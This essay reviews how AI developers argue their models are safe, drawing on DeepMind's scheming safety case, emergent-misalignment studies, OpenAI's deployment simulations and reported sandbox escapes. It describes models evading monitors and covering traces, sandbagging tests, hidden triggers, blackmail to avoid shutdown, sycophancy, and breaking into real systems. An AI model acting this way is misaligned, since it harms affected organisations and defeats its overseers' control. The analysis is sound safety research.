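Nobody can measure how often a dangerous advanced system would have misbehaved in a trial, so some engineers conclude that a developer has to estimate that rate from an understanding of the system. On this view, strong confidence comes mostly from what people knew before the trial, and a clean record adds only a little, as in Littlewood and Strigini's calculations.

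People can reasonably trust something they cannot explain if it and the conditions of its use stay the same. They took aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but in that time the drug did not change, and neither did the kind of bodies it was used on. A developer who wants to extend a clean record to new tools or a more capable model is changing the system or its use, and so has to explain why the record should still apply.

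### What engineers know before they test

Some complex products are extremely reliable. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this because many switches had been running. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could justify such confidence beforehand, and reviewed the kinds of knowledge that might help.

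Engineers outside software often build in a safety margin. If a bridge holds a very heavy load, it will hold a lighter one. This reasoning doesn't apply to software, which fails on particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. It doesn't apply to language models either, because a model that refuses a request in one form may fulfil it in another.

A simple design helps because people can check all of it, though every task requires some complexity. Large neural networks are among the most complex systems engineers build. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train such systems on an objective, such as predicting the next word, instead of writing them line by line to a specification. Developers find out what the systems can do only after training.

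Engineers can also make small changes to a design they already trust. They replace a weak part, test the new one, and use a simple model of the whole to show that the product has improved. Littlewood and Strigini warn that reinforcing one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that was not designed to bear it. In some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. With neural networks, it is hard even to tell which changes are small. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, for instance, the model's behaviour also changed in unrelated conversations.

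In experiments, running several separately written versions of a program, so that the others can outvote one that fails, improved reliability by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. An input that makes one version fail is often difficult for all of them. An AI developer who uses one copy of a model to monitor another should expect this problem to be worse, because both copies share the same weights (the numbers learned in training).

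AI developers have more experience with similar products than any other kind of evidence. Lee and colleagues give an example in which two earlier versions of a model have run safely for over a year and the new version matches or beats them on safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the sample of past products may be too small, and that the new product may not belong in it. They could not say, for example, how similar an automatic landing system is to one that carries the pilot's commands to an aircraft's control surfaces. Developers face the same question when they compare each new language model with earlier ones.

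A formal proof may contain a mistake, and finding the mistake does not show how reliable the program is. Even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but a language model's behaviour is not in that category.

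They also considered combining these kinds of evidence, and expected this to help, but not dramatically. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a recent attempt to combine them, claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed. Anthropic offers four grounds: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the specific training these models received, and an assessment of their alignment. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

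The combined strength of the four lines of evidence depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. If each independently cut the odds of misalignment to a third of their previous value, the four together would cut the odds to one eighty-first. If a well-hidden misalignment would escape all four, they might be worth little more than one. Anthropic lists two relevant limitations. Models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make its experience with earlier models a less reliable guide. Models might also recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would undermine the alignment assessment.

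### How a safety case works

A safety case sets out how such pieces of evidence are supposed to show, together, that a system is safe. Lee and colleagues follow the usual structure, in which a claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, the evidence is facts such as test results, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim.

Suppose a company claims that its AI assistant cannot send client files outside the company. The company argues that files could leave only through the network, and that a firewall blocks every outgoing connection. As evidence, it offers the firewall's settings and a week of attempted transfers that all failed. Then a reviewer notices that the assistant can install software through an internal server that has internet access.

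This is a defeater, a specific doubt that would invalidate a step of the argument if true. The company must close the route, narrow its claim, or show that the server cannot carry files. Another year of failed transfers through the firewall would not help, because the doubt concerns a different route.

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for critical systems, aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The developer has to justify every step of the argument, including the step from a test result to the claim it supports. Reviewers look for doubts about the argument, called defeaters, and can write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not establish its conclusion. They judge each piece of evidence by whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than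 if it were false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio makes. If a doubt survives this review, somebody has to assess the remaining risk and accept it openly.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it were misaligned. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

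In one of the two branches of its argument, DeepMind claims that a misaligned AI would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness means knowing facts about itself and its circumstances and being able to use them. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as they are. For the situational awareness requirement, DeepMind appeals to a consensus among experts.

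The other branch of the argument is that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities, which DeepMind supports with tests. Five tested stealth, including one in which the model had to do something forbidden and then remove the traces, and another in which it had to word prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. Eleven more tested situational awareness, and in most of these the model could finish its task only if it realised it had to change a configuration file. Gemini did poorly enough that DeepMind concluded it could not scheme effectively.

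This is more than a clean record, because the first branch explains why a model's failure on these tests should matter for harm. It also doesn't require establishing the model's goals, because if severe harm really requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect. DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold only for Gemini's immediate successors, for about four months.

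### What the external reviewers found

Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then worked through it together. They modelled the system, imagined ways it could cause harm, checked each step of the argument, weighed the tests and wrote three counter-cases. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people assessing their own work. Bloomfield helped develop Assurance 2.0 and apply it here, so the exercise is not an independent test of the method.

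The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm. In other work, the company had said that society should decide the threshold. Barrett and colleagues therefore set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

#### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers then looked for cases in which people or companies had caused severe harm without unusual stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change that nobody had hidden got through ordinary controls into a powerful system.

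Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it is a weaker example than they suggest. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike cases were also both accidents, so they show that oversight sometimes fails, but not that a saboteur could make it fail on demand. However, an AI that submits thousands of changes would not need that ability, because it would have many chances to get one harmful change through. The CrowdStrike case is enough to show that DeepMind's claim about oversight needed better support than the short paragraph it was given.

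The reviewers also described ways an AI could cause harm with little stealth or awareness of its own. A researcher might test an agent in a sandbox that was mistakenly given a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. An engineer might approve an agent's plausible change to a cloud service, and the change might later bring down hospitals and payment systems. The people around the model may give it the information it lacks through its instructions, its memory or internal documents.

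In one of their scenarios, a model that helps write safety tests slightly loosens a scoring threshold or leaves a gap in a monitor. This does no visible harm during the model's own deployment, but a more capable successor later faces weaker defences. The first model keeps a clean record even though it has made the company less safe.

#### Six objections to the tests

Barrett and colleagues raise six objections to basing the case on behavioural tests. They think any one of these objections, if strong enough, would undermine the case.

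They begin with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model with some strategic awareness could fail a test of that awareness on purpose, so assuming that Gemini performed as well as it could partly assumes that it lacks the awareness being tested. DeepMind acknowledges the possibility but gives no argument that rules it out.

The tests of situational awareness also cover too little. Nine of the eleven depend on noticing that a configuration file needs changing, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. All eleven run in a single session, but a deployed agent might gradually learn about its situation through memory.

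The five stealth tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Only two, on covering tracks and evading a monitor, meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. In one of the latter, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time, although the reviewers think this test measures persuasion more than stealth.

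Their fourth objection is that testing a system as a black box cannot establish the failure rates of around one in a billion that engineers often require where severe harm is possible. Tests of stealth also stop working once a model is stealthy enough to go undetected, and DeepMind had no way to tell when its tests had reached that point.

The reviewers add that the awareness tests measure action rather than awareness. A model may fail to change a file because it does not understand its situation, or because it understands but does not act. Finally, DeepMind gives no argument that behavioural tests are enough to support such a serious claim. Traditional safety engineering would add formal analysis, operating experience, the reasons behind the design, and checks on the organisation itself.

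| Claim | How strongly the reviewers thought the evidence confirmed it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderately |
| Gemini does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderately |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
| Gemini fails the awareness tests | Moderately |
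| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weakly |

The reviewers gave these judgements in words because they considered numerical likelihoods too subjective and because the tests overlap. The evidence is fairly good on what Gemini did in the tests but weak on what it could do in use, partly because DeepMind mostly tested the model in isolation. In the reviewers' sketch of a deployed system, the model is one of eleven components, which also include memory, tools, access controls and human reviewers.

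The sandbagging objection seems the most serious for future models, and the lack of coverage is the easiest to fix. The objection that tests measure only what a model does is harder to apply, since it would count against every test of ability, including those we give to people. That objection is somewhat weaker if a model still fails at a task after testers train it specifically to succeed.

#### DeepMind's side

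DeepMind had already raised many of these doubts in its paper. It noted that AI agents might act faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm, and have superhuman skills that human reviewers could not follow. It warned that companies might have economic reasons to oversee AI less closely than they oversee employees. It also called its thresholds somewhat arbitrary and said its human baselines should be taken "with a pinch of salt". DeepMind still judged the model almost certainly incapable of scheming to cause severe harm.

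The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. That criticism is fair if the document is a case for deploying a model, but perhaps harsh if it is a research paper. The reviewers could not tell which it was. DeepMind cited the case in Gemini's model card, yet in its safety framework it describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

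Barrett and colleagues also call the tests thoughtful, commend DeepMind for releasing them, and find the case unusually explicit about its structure, its dependence on tests and its possible weaknesses. They attribute its gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. The case's explicitness also let outsiders see how much of the argument depended on the claim about human oversight, which no amount of testing Gemini could support.

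### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, so it might distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that is hiding it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its rules. At present, developers can discover jailbreaks only through trial and error. He adds that people don't use AI for many high-stakes tasks because developers cannot fully set the limits of its behaviour.

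A full explanation of how a network works would provide the account this view requires, but two leading research teams have moved away from pursuing one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's team, announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. The team there had long aimed to understand fully how networks work, and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

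Much of that research concerns white-box monitors, which inspect a model's internal activity instead of reading only what it writes. Lindsey considers them urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A clean record from a monitor that reads written reasoning may therefore be weaker evidence of safety for a new model than for an older one.

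Anthropic already uses monitors based on interpretability, but its team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Better tools would miss fewer problems, which would make a clean record more informative, but they would not by themselves explain why a model is safe. If such a monitor finds nothing, the developer has another clean record and still needs to know how often the monitor misses problems.

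Interpretability comes closer to explaining a model's behaviour when something has already gone wrong. Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate cyber incidents and attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions, where the cause may depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If investigators can identify the cause and show that a fix removes it, they have reason to expect good behaviour beyond the cases they have retested. Yudkowsky and Soares complained that AI developers never do this.

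### Proofs about the surrounding software

Formal verification can prove that a program has a property in every case its assumptions cover, which testing usually cannot. Lee and colleagues list it as evidence for AI safety cases, mainly for showing that containment works and that a system stays within fixed rules. For example, an AI system with no access to an outside network cannot send sensitive data over one.

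Such a proof covers the software around a model, including its sandbox, access controls or the program that approves its tool requests, but not the model's dispositions. To prove that a model will never deceive a user, someone would first have to define deception precisely enough for a computer to check for it in every conversation the model might have.

A proof about the sandbox is still valuable because it does not depend on the model's goals or past behaviour. If the sandbox has no way out, a more capable successor cannot find one either. This follows Littlewood and Strigini's advice to put safety functions into separate, simple subsystems that people can understand even if they cannot understand the rest of the product.

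But the proof's assumptions also have to hold in practice. A verified sandbox offers little protection if a researcher gives the agent a privileged account, or if the agent persuades an employee to relax its restrictions. An agent that browses the web or manages a cloud service also needs some of the access that a strict sandbox would block. The proof can then show that the agent uses only permitted tools, but not that it uses them well.

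### Starting without a full list of hazards

In a traditional safety case, engineers list a system's hazards before anyone uses it. Lee and colleagues consider this infeasible for AI because developers can discover some capabilities and risks only through deployment or testing that resembles it. Based on a review of 112 studies, they propose a "discovery-driven" pattern that lets developers add hazards to the case as they find them.

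The main claim in this pattern is limited to particular tasks, conditions and controls. The developer supports it by showing that the controls work, such as isolation of the system and limits on how often people can use it. When testing reveals a hazard, such as a model leaking its hidden instructions, the developer investigates the mechanism, adds a safeguard and tests again to estimate the remaining risk. Each discovery changes the safety case, so the evidence has to be recent and repeatable.

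This is more realistic than pretending to have a complete list, and it turns the lessons of iterative deployment into explicit claims that others can check. It depends on developers continuing to monitor the system after release. Lee and colleagues found that at most about 10% of the studies they reviewed connected safety claims to monitoring during operation and to decisions about what to do next.

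For undiscovered hazards, however, the pattern relies almost entirely on the controls. A developer can explain and fix only the failures it has seen, so a model that has misbehaved, been thoroughly investigated and passed new tests may have a better safety case than one that has never misbehaved. If the first sign of a hazard could be a catastrophe, the developer has to show that the controls would contain the hazard even though nobody has identified it.

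## Whether behaviour in narrow tests carries over to real use

Developers who add hazards to a safety case as they find them need tests that reveal those hazards. A test can do this only if it resembles real use in whatever respect causes the behaviour, and most tests are far narrower than real use. Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure what narrow tests can miss. Some have trained models that pass the usual tests but fail slightly altered ones, and OpenAI has compared forecasts from simulated use with its models' behaviour after release.

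### Ways a test can be narrow

Testers usually select their prompts. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, contains real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that four successive GPT-5 models all scored 0% for unsafe answers to the set's prompts about extremism. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the rate of extremist content was 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5, 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The test results gave no sign that the newest model produced such content far more often than the oldest.

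The format of a question also limits what it can reveal. A multiple-choice question that lists three possible actions can't show that the model would have taken a fourth. Many tests score one reply to one message, so they miss anything that develops over a conversation. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites an attack that gradually escalates a conversation by building on the model's own replies. The attack got GPT-4 to break its rules in 56% of attempts.

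A test without tools cannot reveal behaviour that depends on them. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking.

Tests are also short, so they can miss harm that builds up over time. If someone talks to a chatbot every day for months, each flattering reply may look harmless even if the combined effect is not. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

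### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety benchmarks work like questionnaires. Each item describes a situation in a few lines, and the model answers which action is right or what it would do. In one item, the model is a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a language model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what AI agents do. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information, carries out its commands and stores its memories. Anyone who infers an agent's safety from a questionnaire assumes that the bare model's answers match what the model does inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour in one situation predicts its behaviour in others.

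One of the paper's illustrations is a questionnaire item in which a model works at an AI company that will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training. The model could secretly copy itself to avoid this, and must say whether it will. A real agent in that position would get one cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, among others about lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out that it had a choice to make.

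The agent would also have far more options than a questionnaire offers, and could combine steps that each look harmless. It would adapt to the results of its actions. Its scaffold might prompt it to plan, or let it remember earlier sessions, which a model answering a single question can't do.

Several findings that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite suggest that these differences matter. Models that refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In one set of experiments, agents from all the leading developers resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, in up to 96% of runs. In another, standard training on people's preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent.

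Some of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's other evidence is weaker. For instance, they point out that tools greatly improve a model's accuracy on questions about dates, but this concerns what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The most direct evidence would come from asking many models what they would do in a situation, putting agents built on them in that situation, and checking how often the agents' actions match the models' answers. Psychologists similarly expect a personality questionnaire to predict how people behave outside the test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that it is still an open question whether models' answers predict agents' behaviour. Until that is settled, a good score on a questionnaire supports little more than a claim about the model's answers.

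Watching agents act is a better test, but it can still cover too few scenarios. Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in its original blackmail tests. Researchers following up that work then studied different failures, such as an agent altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. If a model no longer blackmails anyone in the original tests, that is not much reason to expect it to keep honest records.

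### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

The clearest evidence that a badly behaved model can pass a standard test comes from research on emergent misalignment, the broad change in GPT-4o's behaviour that followed its training on insecure code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the original study, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share rose to about 50%.

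In the variant most relevant to interpreting a clean record, the fine-tuned model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A tester who did not know the trigger could ask the eight questions thousands of times and see no misbehaviour.

Cues that trigger misaligned behaviour can also arise without anyone planting them. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in Python code, even if they had looked fine when asked the same questions normally. The closer a question's format was to the training data, the stronger the effect.

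In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined ways developers might try to remove misalignment, including diluting bad training data with good data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest ordinary. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when they changed the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The model also kept its accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the misalignment either.

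Another remedy is to train the model on good conversations afterwards. After training on 10,000 of them, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code looked almost perfectly aligned on the usual questions. With a code-like format, its rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though only 0.41%.

In the original study, models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the users in the training data had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class. The researchers also retested this result with GPT-4.1. The model trained this way still passed the usual questions, but when the same questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned.

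Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a model needs any good examples to learn this kind of split. The study trained three open models only on harmful medical advice, and every training request included an instruction to put the answer inside a pair of tags. When the usual questions included that instruction, 12% to 23% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 1% when they didn't.

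| Model and training | Misaligned answers to the usual questions | With a cue | The cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 8.7% | A fishing trip (one question) |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Code-like answer format |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% | Code-like answer format |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% | Mention of a class |
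| Qwen 2.5, harmful medical advice inside tags | 0% | 22.8% | Instruction to use the tags |

The cue doesn't have to match the training data exactly. One of Saxena's models was trained on examples that told it to begin its reply with "it looks like a duck". It gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that instruction, and 23.8% of the time when the phrase was changed to "it quacks like a duck". A tester could therefore find a cue by accident. For other training subjects, misaligned answers were less confined to prompts with a cue. Models trained on risky financial advice gave them 6% to 16% of the time without one, so an ordinary test would have caught them.

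The fish example shows how much a tester gains from knowing what to look for. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 mentions fishing, and the model gives a misaligned answer in 8.7% of those and never otherwise. A million conversations would then contain about 87 misaligned answers. A tester who sampled conversations at random would need about 34,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the problem, while one who asked only about fishing trips would need 33.

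### How far the fine-tuning results reach

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implies. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. This apparent effect was due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could switch models repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

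This is a good reason to doubt that training on insecure code gives a model a stable bad character, but it shouldn't reassure anyone relying on a test that found no misbehaviour. If something as trivial as the length of the training examples can determine whether misbehaviour appears, a tester has even less idea which features of a test matter.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, object to how researchers measure the effect. Most studies reuse the original method, asking about fifty questions at most, sometimes fewer than ten, and reporting a single overall score. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, on eight open models and thirteen sets of training data. They left out items on the subject of the training data and compared nearly all of the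 models with versions trained on good answers to the same prompts. Those versions showed almost no change, so the effect still appeared under a much stricter test. But models with nearly the same overall score could misbehave in very different ways, and a developer who saw only the score would miss those differences.

All these researchers deliberately trained their models on bad data, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that answers to their questions may not predict practical harm. The experiments show that a model can answer standard questions without any sign of a problem and still misbehave seriously elsewhere. They do not show how often this happens in commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues think it could happen there, because any misaligned examples that get into a real training set will be mixed with many more good ones, as in their recipe experiment.

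### Simulating a deployment before release

If tests mislead because their prompts differ from real ones, developers can test with real prompts. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, take conversations that users had with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. AI graders then measure how often each known kind occurs, and those rates become the forecast. After release, the same graders measure the rates in real conversations to check how accurate the forecast was.

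The study tracked 20 categories, from hate and self-harm to fabricating facts and lying about tool results. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded conversations with file attachments, business accounts and OpenAI's coding product. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at how it behaved. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

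The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses concerned extremism, where every model scored 0%, so the scores could not show a change in either direction. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

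The forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but a simpler method did about as well. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 would have given a slightly better average score across the 20 categories, although the simulation was closer in 11 of them. The researchers had predicted before the release that the simulation would do better, and they report that the data do not support this.

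Their explanation is that many rates hardly changed between the two models, so the old rate was already a good predictor of the new one. Where the rate did change by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's prediction was closer than the old rate in 8 of 11 categories. This is a fair defence, since developers most need a warning when a rate is about to change. But developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't rely on the simulation only where it does well.

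The largest error concerned calculator hacking. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so OpenAI would have expected a steep fall, when the rate actually more than tripled. Most of the error seems to have come from technical differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers found that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect a mismatch in how they generated the replies, and say they have since fixed it.

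Tool use remains harder to test. An agent's next step often depends on files and websites that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the tools. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, the researchers gave this second model copies of the code and records of past tool results. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Without the code and records, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

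Outsiders can also use the method, but less accurately. With a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

### A limit on unknown misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, and found none. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies.

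By the rule of three, a perfect monitor that found nothing in 700,000 replies would rule out a rate above about 1 in 233,000. The researchers' limit of 0.00286% is nearly seven times higher because they assume only that the audit would detect any new kind of behaviour that appears at least ten times. They also allow for up to ten unknown kinds and accept a 5% chance of missing at least one, which allows a 0.5% chance of missing each kind. A kind that occurred at the limit would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

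This is a good example of how to report a clean record, because readers can see each assumption and change it. The most doubtful assumption is that the audit never misses a kind of behaviour with ten cases. The evidence for this is that the audit, run on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it rests on one relatively common behaviour. The limit would rise to about 0.01% if the audit needed 50 cases instead of ten, and there would be no limit on how often a behaviour occurs if the audit could not recognise it at all.

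The claim is also modest for a product of this size. A service that gave 100 million replies a day could produce almost 2,900 cases of a new kind of misbehaviour a day without exceeding the limit. The audit used conversations recorded after release, so it could not have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4.

The researchers acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting for this, as other methods for estimating rare failures do. That would still not be enough if a new model came with new tools, because conversations with its predecessor contain no occasion to use them. They also warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in a model's capabilities. Another advantage of the simulation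 over ordinary tests is that models recognise it as a test about as rarely as they mistake real use for one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o that flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed the company's checks.

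The automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and those with the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the measured results were positive.

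The trial with users was a bounded deployment, and its good result provided almost no evidence about whether the model was sycophantic. People tend to like a model that flatters them, at least for a while, so a sycophantic model was at least as likely as a sound one to earn good ratings. Sycophancy may even have contributed to the good ratings. The testers' unease was vague and subjective, but it was better evidence because a sound model would have been less likely to provoke it.

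OpenAI's account of the cause also shows why testing changes separately can mislead. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Wider use revealed the update's sycophancy within two days of the full release, which supports OpenAI's view that developers learn things from deployment that they do not learn from tests. But the small trial had failed to reveal it, so OpenAI found out only after releasing the update to everyone. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the ratings are good.

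### When the limits of the test fail

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the environment beforehand, but the models found flaws in it that nobody had known about. A clean record from an isolated test depends on the isolation, which can fail even after such checks.

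OpenAI had warnings before the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent communicating through a forbidden channel and gaining internet access it should not have had. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May incident was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitors covered most of its staff's use of coding agents but did not run on these tests. The company later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. Stuff (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach days after Hugging Face had detected and contained it.

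OpenAI also ran the tests without some safeguards that its customers' versions have, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. When it later added ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. So bad test results, like good ones, may not carry over to a product, and a developer has to know which safeguards were running before concluding that the product is safe or unsafe.

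OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner.

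The earliest of these incidents took place in April, and nobody noticed it until the review in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed either. Until the review, Anthropic might have believed that all of its more than 140,000 tests had been contained, because nobody had looked closely enough to find the exceptions. A spot check might also have missed them, since a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

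It is less clear what the incidents show about the models. One recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Another considered that the systems might be real, but convinced itself they were not. The newest stopped when it realised its target was real, although it had already broken in. Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also initially judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were following instructions in what they had been told was a simulation.

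By September, Anthropic had revised that judgement and identified two recurring alignment problems in the incidents: the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The revised reading seems right, at least for the model that carried on after recognising that its target was real. A false instruction can explain why that model began the attack, but not why it continued after recognising this.

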